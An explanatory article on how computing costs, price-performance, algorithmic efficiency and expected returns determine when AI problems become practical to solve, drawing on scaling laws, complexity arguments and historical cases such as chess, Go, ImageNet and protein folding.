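# How cost, computing power and expected revenue affect when hard AI problems are solved

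## What it takes for a solvable problem to become practical

In 2019, OpenAI used about $43,000 worth of computing time to train the language model GPT-2, far more than most people could spend on an experiment. In January 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a standard set of tests for about $73 (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

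Many problems in artificial intelligence are delayed by money, or people expect them to be. Somebody knows a method that works, or probably would, but it costs too much to run or would bring in no income to offset the cost. The length of the delay depends on the price of computing, how much computing the best available method needs, and how much developers and investors will spend in the hope of a return. Researchers who forecast AI progress use these quantities to estimate when problems will be solved.

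A problem is *solvable in principle* if some known procedure would solve it given a large enough finite amount of computation and money. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, list chess, Go and backgammon among the games that infinite computing power would make trivial, since a program could work through every possible line of play. They note that predicting the stock market or driving a car would still seem hard. One proposed solution to such problems is AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The requirement that the amount be finite excludes AIXI, because Leike and Hutter prove that no finite computation can even approximate it, although one can approximate a slightly relaxed version.

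A problem is *practical* if someone is able and willing to pay what a solution costs. Whether a problem is practical therefore depends on who is paying. GPT-2 was practical for OpenAI in 2019 and became practical for a hobbyist some years later. A solvable problem can be very far from practical. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical treatment of AIXI, describes the assumption that a computer of "sufficient power" can behave intelligently as the basis of AI, but sets aside the question of how much power is sufficient. That is the main question for anyone who has to pay for the machine. It may matter to theorists too. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that the time and memory a solution needs are philosophically important in themselves, even once we know that a solution exists.

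### Counting computation

The unit of computation is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of a V100, an Nvidia chip with a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. If one V100 runs for 2,500 days at 30% of that speed, it performs 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For older models whose hardware details were never published, researchers estimate the computation from the size of the network. Running the network once takes about two operations per connection, and learning from the result brings that to about six.

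*Training compute* is the computation used to produce a model. *Inference compute* is what the finished model uses each time it does work, and sellers charge for it by the *token*, a small unit of text, code or image. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later user, whereas inference costs money on every task (though that cost has also been falling, for instance on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests). To some extent, one kind of compute can substitute for the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics and science from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. It also notes that research and development takes up most of the computing that AI companies pay for, so the price of one training run understates what a new model costs.

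*Price-performance* is the amount of computation a dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay for Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, notes that it can rise either because chips do more work for the same price or because the same chips sell for less. Cloud rental rates are a convenient proxy because they already include electricity and the owner's profit.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The GPT-2 case happens to separate it from price-performance rather well. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the model in 24 hours for $672, on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips that rented for $28 an hour; the figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. His 2026 run used the same kind of machine, at about $24 an hour, and took three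 hours. The rent fell by a seventh, then, and better training methods and software account for nearly all the rest of a ninefold saving. (The two runs may not have aimed at exactly the same target, so "ninefold" is rough.)

*Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a new method needs a third as much computation as the base-year method, a 10²⁵ FLOP run with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

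The multiplication is accurate only if a better method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, and this seems to be false for some of the most important methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses an experiment that compared the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The same article argues that much of what researchers have labelled algorithmic progress may be better training data. Gains also may not compound, because an improvement on one year's tasks may not carry over to the tasks people care about three years later.

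### The affordability condition

With these terms the cost of computation is a division:

cost = FLOP required ÷ FLOP per dollar

A project goes ahead when the value its backers expect from it exceeds that cost and someone can raise the money. The expected value is what success would be worth multiplied by the chance of success, so a 10% chance at $50 billion counts as $5 billion. A careful budget would also add salaries, data and failed experiments to the cost of computation.

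A project needs both funding and an expected return, and it can have one without the other. A small laboratory may find no lender even if it is right that a model would earn back ten times its cost, and a rich company may have the cash but expect no return. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were, according to Bengio and colleagues, in line with what past experience with larger models predicted.

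Forecasters often combine the availability of capital and the reason to spend it into one quantity, *willingness to spend*, the largest sum a developer will put into one training run or project. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes, caps this sum at 1% of the largest country's yearly output, by analogy with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Using one quantity is convenient but obscures whether a project lacks capital or a reason to spend it.

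Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run needs 10²⁸ FLOP and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. The run costs $10 billion, ten times the developer's budget of $1 billion. That gap can narrow as better methods reduce the FLOP needed, better or cheaper chips increase the FLOP a dollar buys, and the budget grows. If each of these improves by a steady factor every year, the gap shrinks each year by the product of the three factors. The wait in years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of that product.

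| Invented case | Requirement falls, per year | FLOP per dollar rises, per year | Budget grows, per year | Combined factor | Years until affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing budget | 3× | 1.3× | 2× | 7.8× | about 1.1 |
| Flat budget | 3× | 1.3× | none | 3.9× | about 1.7 |
| Flat budget, slower efficiency gains | 1.5× | 1.3× | none | 1.95× | about 3.5 |

With the growing budget, the developer has $2 billion after one year, when the run costs about $2.6 billion, and can afford the run a few weeks later. In the slowest case the run still costs about $1.35 billion after three years.

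Because the date depends on the logarithm of the compute required, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the requirement and still get the date nearly right when all the trends are steep. If the estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP was a hundred times too low, the run would be delayed by a little over two years in the fastest case and almost seven in the slowest. This difference is one reason to examine the growth rates closely.

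The expected value of the result can also delay a run. If backers think the result is worth $1.5 billion, a doubling budget stops helping once it passes that amount. The budget would cover the run after 1.1 years, when it costs about $2.2 billion, but sensible backers would wait until the cost drops below $1.5 billion, after about 1.4 years.

Some models apply the efficiency gain to the computation available instead of the computation required. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines investment and price-performance to estimate the physical FLOP available in a given year, then adjusts this for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP. Dividing the requirement by three leads to the same date as multiplying the available computation by three, but doing both counts the gain twice.

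### Where the money and the value come from

Whether someone can raise the money depends partly on company accounts. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. *Free cash flow* is the cash a business generates from its operations minus capex. A firm with $100 billion of operating cash and $80 billion of capex has $20 billion left for everything else. Most firms with sums this large are *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud and data-center companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Younger AI companies tend to report *annualized revenue*, or run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. A company with $1 billion of revenue last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if its revenue over the past twelve months was only $6 billion.

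Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the biggest training runs at about $500 million in early 2026, and report projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. They warn that companies may cut their investments sharply if these fail to bring in revenue, in which case progress would depend more on algorithmic efficiency.

The value side is harder to measure. One rough measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best time horizon for software tasks in 2025 was about 2.5 hours at 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%; newer models have passed both marks. Because the time horizon is measured in human working time, it can be converted into wages. If skilled work costs $100 an hour (another invented figure), a 2.5-hour task is worth up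 to $250 in saved labor. A model that succeeds half the time saves at most $125 per attempt on average, before subtracting the cost of inference and of checking the result.

Buyers may also not want the whole problem solved. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modeled how far a firm should automate visual tasks. Each further step in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often does best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Using a survey of 3,778 domain experts, among other data, they estimated that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of the labor pay in tasks open to computer vision, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when one service supplies every firm in the economy, because the development cost is spread over many more users. This estimate comes from a model and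 covers only one branch of AI, but it suggests that a supplier with many customers can profit from solving a problem that would not be worth solving for any single customer.

### Three claims about cost

People who write about cost and AI progress often run three claims together.

The mildest view is that cost delays a solution but changes little else. A method exists, but it isn't used until someone can pay for it, as in the worked example above.

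Whether cost decides which problems people try to solve is a separate question. A problem with no paying customer may go untried indefinitely, even after it has become cheap to solve by the standards of other projects. Demand can also affect the price of computing. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes an argument by Thompson and Spanuth that heavily used applications move into a "fast lane" of specialized chips, while those with little demand stay on general-purpose processors. If that is right, work on neglected problems has a higher price per FLOP as well as a smaller budget.

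Falling cost is enough to solve a problem only if there is a known procedure that the money could buy, and for some problems nobody has one. Even a working system may go unused. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that a machine's ability to do a task is necessary for automation but does not guarantee it, because business habits and local history also matter. In healthcare, Bengio and colleagues write, diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. A forecast of when AI will do some job in the economy has to include this delay, although it affects when a solution is used rather than when it is found.

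Historical cases and measured prices are mainly evidence about whether cost delays solutions. If an old method starts to work once machines get cheaper, and little else has changed, cost was probably holding it back. If a new idea arrived at the same time, the two effects can't be separated. Dated forecasts mostly rest on the assumption that cost delays solutions, which they can't test until their dates arrive. The useful evidence on whether cost decides what people try comes from company accounts, investment models, surveys of researchers and cases of projects that firms funded or dropped. All of it is incomplete, since a problem nobody attempted leaves few records. The claim that enough money and computing power will solve a problem is easier to refute than to establish. A proof that no finite computation solves a problem refutes the claim for that problem, but a falling cost per task supports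 it only for tasks that some system could already do at a higher price.

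## Mathematical arguments about what cheaper computing can reach

When a problem needs a fixed amount of computation, cheaper computing quickly makes it affordable to solve. But the amount often depends on how much of the problem someone wants to solve, and it can grow much faster than any budget, as in the standard example of chess.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would follow every legal move and every reply until the game ended, then work backward to find the first move with the best result it could force. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first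 move, but his figures actually give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

Shannon still proposed a way for a machine to play good chess. It would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula that gave, for example, 9 points for a queen and 5 for a rook. Even this would be slow, because three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. Shannon therefore wanted the program to pick out promising lines, as people do. In one experiment he cites, a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

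### What a yearly gain in computation buys

Suppose that solving a problem of size n costs k × bⁿ, where k and b are constants. In chess, n can be the number of moves the program looks ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and b the number of legal moves in each position. If a developer can afford an amount of computation C today, and this grows by a factor g every year, the largest n within reach after t years satisfies

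k × bⁿ = C × gᵗ

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(C/k) / ln b + t × (ln g / ln b)

The first term is the initial reach, and each year adds ln g / ln b to it, so reach grows linearly even though computation grows exponentially.

A common estimate of b for chess is 35. If computation doubles every two years, g is √2 and the yearly gain is 0.347 / 3.555, or a little under 0.1, so the program searches about one move by one side further ahead each decade. Shannon's figure of 30 gives almost the same answer. Making the program ten times faster gives a one-time gain of about two-thirds of a move. Even if computation quadrupled every year, each extra move would take about two and a half years.

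A program can search deeper by skipping moves that cannot affect its choice. Once it has found one strong reply to a bad move, it can ignore the other 34. If it always tries the best reply first, it has to examine every alternative for only one of the two sides, and the number of positions falls from about 35ⁿ to about 35^(n/2). This is equivalent to reducing b from 35 to √35, or about 5.9. The logarithm of b halves, so the program can search about one move deeper every five years.

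For other problems, the required computation grows much more slowly than exponentially. If it grows as n³ and available computation doubles every two years, the largest solvable n doubles every six years. Cheaper machines alone can make such a problem practical. When the required computation grows exponentially, cheaper machines raise the largest solvable n only a little each decade, and a large advance has to come from a better method.

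### The combinatorial explosion

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his survey with other scientists' comments as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He attributed much of AI's disappointing record to a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows very rapidly as a program is given more of them. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He thought programs succeeded only where people had supplied a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject.

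John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and normally used the word "heuristic" for a device that reduces it. He added that chess programs usually went wrong by failing to examine a line of play, and less often by misjudging the final position.

Lighthill seems to have been right about the limits of exhaustive search but wrong that they would keep machines from doing several tasks. He thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been wasted. Phones now do both, using methods that learn from examples. Even when one procedure takes exponentially many steps to solve a problem, another may take far fewer. For example, Shannon estimated that chess has about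 10¹²⁰ variations but only about 10⁴³ positions, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. A method that stored one answer per position would need vastly less computation than one that searched every variation, though still far too much to be practical.

### Power laws in training

The *loss* of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly with training compute C:

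loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

When the developer chooses the model size well and has enough data, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, and halving it again takes a million times more.

The philosopher Toby Ord considers this a very poor return. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually regard such polynomial growth as manageable, but the powers they meet in practice rarely exceed 3. Ord also argues that better algorithms have not fixed the problem, because they reduce the compute required, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate he uses, without changing the exponent. He told 80,000 Hours that after one more halving of the error, a further one would probably be "game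 over".

One reply is that people pay for what a model can do, not for low loss itself. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide large changes in ability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) compares an earlier model, Gopher, with Chinchilla, which was trained with the same compute but was a quarter of the size and used about four times as much text. Chinchilla's loss on one standard text collection was about 4% lower. With Kaplan's exponent, a reduction of that size would take a little over twice the compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, a gain of about a quarter of the distance from Gopher's score to that of human experts. This is only one pair of models, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that overlap between the training and test texts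 may have artificially lowered Chinchilla's loss, but the comparison does show that a small change in loss can accompany a large change in test scores.

Ord partly accepts this, noting that income may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, which would make expensive training worthwhile despite the poor scaling. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that slow average returns would also matter less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Whether such thresholds are common is an empirical question, and it can't be settled from the loss curves.

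Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the formula. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and they gave this floor its own term:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the floor, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable connections) and D the number of training tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit of this formula was faulty, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit agreed with Hoffmann's two other methods, which had suggested increasing model size and data roughly equally. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models.

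A more recent fit to the Chinchilla data, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), puts the loss floor at about 1.9 and the exponents α and β at about 0.35 and 0.46. If a developer splits compute C optimally between model size and training data, the loss above the floor falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.2. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes about 33 times as much compute.

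The figures of 33 and a million do not really conflict, because the first is for halving avoidable loss and the second is for halving total loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent near 0.05 when they fit a power law with no floor. With a floor of 1.9, a model at a loss of 2.5 would reach 2.2 after a 33-fold increase in compute. That would lower its total loss by only 12% but halve its avoidable loss, the part above the floor. Ord's million describes total loss fairly well over the range Kaplan studied, but it is a poor guide to how much a model has left to learn. Close to the floor it is too optimistic even for total loss, because no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2.5. Chinchilla's curve bends away from a power law, which Ord takes as a sign of even worse scaling,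 but a floor would produce such a bend by itself.

Ten years of doubling every two years multiplies computation by 32. The effect depends heavily on the kind of cost:

| Problem | How cost grows | What 32 times the computation buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chess search without pruning | 35ⁿ | About one more move by one side |
| Chess search with ideal pruning | About 5.9ⁿ | About two more moves |
| Invented problem with cubic cost | n³ | A problem 3.2 times as large |
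| Total training loss, Kaplan's exponent | (1/loss)²⁰ | 16% lower loss |
| Training loss above the floor, 2026 fit | About (1/loss above floor)⁵ | Half the loss above the floor |

These training laws are summaries of experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against treating them as universal theorems. They extrapolated well in at least one important case, when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But Kaplan and colleagues expected their own law to fail by about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because the data would grow too slowly to support the predicted loss. GPT-4 used more than that, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Ord's figures, but by then Hoffmann's recommendation to increase data faster had removed the reason for that limit.

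*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives some reason to doubt Ord's hope that someone will find a learning method with much better returns. It predicts how loss falls with more data, using two properties of the text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context lengthens, and how quickly the correlation between distant tokens fades. The prediction matched trained models without further adjustment. If the result holds generally, slow returns to data come largely from language itself, and a new design might not improve them much. The result may not apply to a system that learns from something other than a large body of text.

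### Ideals that no budget covers

AIXI is a precisely defined, idealized agent that takes exhaustive search to its limit. Before each action, it considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No machine can do this exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general procedure can identify them all.

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps for each decision. If computing power doubles every two years, the agent can therefore consider programs one bit longer every two years. A thousand bits holds about one sentence of text, and at that length the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹, far more than Shannon's count for chess. The agent can be computed in principle, but waiting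 for cheaper machines would not make it practical.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible for a different reason. They hold that people are complex systems whose behavior we cannot capture in any model, with or without computers. If they are right, more spending will not help, because no procedure for building such a machine exists. Their argument is weakest where it infers that a machine cannot be competent in a world it cannot fully model. A chess program plays well without modeling a grandmaster, so perhaps a machine can act competently in a complex world without capturing all of its behavior. Chess is a closed world, however, and Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with open-ended ones. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, citing leaked test questions and badly constructed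 tests, which may weaken a reply based on those scores but does not show that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

### Is learning human behavior intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. It concludes that AI systems built in the near future can be "at best decoys".

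The proof concerns an idealized engineer who can draw examples of situations paired with human behavior. The engineer must find a program of limited size that responds to new situations in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting together a timetable. A method counts as fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found fast methods for the whole class, and most computer scientists believe that none exist.

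The claim is strong because its standard of success is low, and it also covers approximations to human behavior. But it requires the engineer's method to work in great generality. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek of a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real developers make many such assumptions when they choose a network design.

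Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), identifies a more serious gap. The informal argument is about human behavior, but the proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Some such sources may be impossible to learn quickly, but the proof does not show that human behavior, which presumably has a good deal of structure, is one of them. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that nobody has shown general AI to be inevitable.

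NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is NP-hard, yet researchers have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points, and a slightly longer tour can often be found with little computation. But some problems are just as hard to approximate as to solve exactly, and modern cryptography relies on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every randomly chosen case. A proof that cheaper computing cannot produce human-like behavior would have to cover the behavior people exhibit and the accuracy users need. The smooth fall in language-model loss suggests that at least the text people write is not a worst case, although predicting text is only part of behaving like a person.

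## Historical cases of problems that waited for cheaper machines

We can't tell from worst-case proofs how often a real problem needed only a faster computer. One example is the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. In 1996, a theorem-proving program called EQP proved it after running for five weeks on a computer that executed 50 million instructions per second (50 MIPS). A 1-MIPS machine, the usual kind in AI research during the 1980s, would have needed almost five years.

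The roboticist Hans Moravec argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that slow machines held back a generation of AI research. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Falling prices gave researchers more machines instead of faster ones.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Power |
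|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Under 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Military funding fell after the Vietnam War, and when it rose again in the early 1980s, more research groups had to share it. Moravec also blames habit, since some researchers still felt the early machines should have been powerful enough. By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer was so cheap that nobody needed to spend less on one. The power available to AI programs then roughly doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

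Programs that read printed text improved about when this argument predicts. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples followed once computers exceeded 100 MIPS. Memory and learning methods also improved in those years, so processing speed may not fully explain the timing.

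### Raw power or new ideas

Moravec first made the case in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He compared AI to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and easy with a strong one. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed but that computers were too slow to run them.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, called this claim "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-pixel image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force method for vision on one picture if such a method existed. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time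 would necessarily produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, but he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted.

This is a good objection, because a slow computer with enough memory can still run a known procedure. But Moravec had also argued that faster machines would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment. A researcher who waits two days to see how each change affects a single image can try fewer than 200 changes a year. Expensive computing can therefore delay the discovery of a method as well as its use.

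### The price of a brain

In 1976 Moravec estimated that the human nervous system had about a million times the power of a PDP-10. A comparable small computer cost about $1,000 when bought in quantity, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold within ten years, which would have cut the cost of human-equivalent computing power to $1 million by 1986.

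By 1998 he had a more careful estimate. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to match the edge and motion detection of the human retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the two gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He thought such a machine would make economic sense only when it cost about $1,000, and he expected the price to fall that far before 2030.

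In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains why his predicted date for human-level AI moved. He raised his estimate of the computation needed a hundredfold, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and he gave up hope first of a project on the scale of Apollo and then of an AI supercomputer. According to his 1976 figures, computing had usually become ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, cutting the budget from $1 million to $1,000 adds fifteen years to the wait, more than the ten years added by the higher estimate of computation.

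The hardware forecast has held up well. The V100 chip reached Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2017, counting a FLOP as roughly one instruction. By the early 2020s, gaming cards that cost $1,000 to $2,000 could do low-precision arithmetic at similar speeds. A home computer with such a card still can't do everything a person can, so either the estimate was too low or no one has found the right program.

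Moravec's economic forecast was less accurate. He saw no reason to tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, but AI companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. The explanation is in his own essay, where he notes that a large computer can do the training once and its owner can copy the result into many cheaper machines. The cost therefore need not be weighed against a single worker.

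### Chess

Chess is close to a pure case of a problem that waited for faster machines, because Shannon had published a workable search procedure in 1950. Deep Blue's designer wrote that one of his original aims was to see what would happen if an existing kind of chess machine ran a thousand times faster (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*). The machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 had 480 custom chips and examined 200 million positions per second. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) for chess, because an ordinary program of the time used about 16,000 instructions to examine each position. For any other purpose, Deep Blue had about 1,000 MIPS.

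IBM funded Deep Blue for the publicity. The company knew how valuable a win would be when it hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989, according to EBSCO's account of Hsu's career. *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) puts the cost of the victory at about $5 million. Other computer makers had sponsored chess programs since the 1960s for similar reasons, which is why chess avoided the 1-MIPS plateau.

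Deep Blue needed more than speed to beat Kasparov. It lost to him in 1996, and Campbell recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that the team then doubled the machine's speed and added much more knowledge of what makes a position good. The team's rule was that ten times the speed adds 200 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a player 200 points stronger scores about 76% of the points in a match. Doubling the speed would then add only about 60 Elo points. Since Deep Blue won the rematch by one point, 3.5 to 2.5, the added knowledge may have decided it. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also credited selective deepening of the search and a database of grandmaster games.

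In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found from records of actual systems that the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked with the Kasparov matches and fell after IBM won. Alterio reports that ten years after IBM's victory, a home version of the program that had just beaten the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, sold for $137.50.

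### Go

The same kind of search works for Go in principle, but Go has many more possible moves. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat the best Go players.

In 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue's win at chess, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, and they think the true figure may be higher. With plain search, that increase would let a Go program look only one or two moves further ahead, so most of the advance had to come from other methods. In 2006 researchers had introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many games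 onward from it. AlphaGo combined this with neural networks that learned from human games and from games against itself. Google paid for the work and, like IBM, got a very public demonstration of its research.

The cost then fell quickly. In 2019 David Wu trained KataGo, a Go program, for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had trained on thousands of chips for two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about one-fiftieth as much computation. One of his changes was to have the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end, which gave it more to learn from every game. Wu's employer, the trading firm Jane Street, supplied the computers. Neither a trading firm nor a single programmer would have been likely to pay for AlphaGo, but once DeepMind had shown that the approach worked, the cost of repeating it fell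 to a level they could afford.

### Image recognition

Researchers had been using convolutional networks, which scan a picture with many small learned filters, to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered a much larger one, AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

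AlexNet trained for five or six days on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each. Their combined top speed was around 3 trillion operations per second, thousands of times that of the 500-MIPS machines Moravec describes in 1998. The same training would have taken decades on one of those machines. The Toronto team paid little for this increase because people who bought video games had already paid for developing the chips.

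A researcher with the same two graphics cards in 1998 would still have lacked the training data. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs in ImageNet, which academics began to publish in 2009 after paying online workers to sort the images. AlexNet also used newer techniques that made deep networks faster to train and less likely to memorize their examples. According to Gwern Branwen's *'experience curve' directory*, by 2018 someone could train an ImageNet network in three hours for $25, and OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months since 2012.

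### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. By the early 1970s, biologists had good evidence that the sequence of amino acids usually determines the shape, so in principle a computer could find the shape by simulating the forces between the atoms. A moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, too many to check one by one. Simulation avoids checking them all, but its time steps must be so small that one millisecond of folding takes hundreds of billions of them.

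D. E. Shaw Research, a private company financed by the hedge-fund founder David Shaw, built a special supercomputer called Anton to simulate protein folding. Anton began running in 2008. Within a few years it had simulated the folding of a dozen small proteins, each with fewer than 100 amino acids, though many important proteins have several hundred.

The 2020 version of DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 examples that laboratories had worked out over half a century, mostly at public expense. It trained for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips and scored about 92 out of 100 for similarity to the true structures in that year's international contest. A new method and decades of data solved the part of the problem that most biologists cared about, while simulating large proteins remained expensive, so AlphaFold is a poor example of an old method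 becoming affordable. Simulation is still useful because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not show how the protein folds into it.

### Estimates of computing's share

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power had contributed in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure and oil exploration. For each they fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

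where b is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Domain | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |

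The weather figure was lower for forecasts further ahead, falling to as little as 73%. In all five domains, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power.

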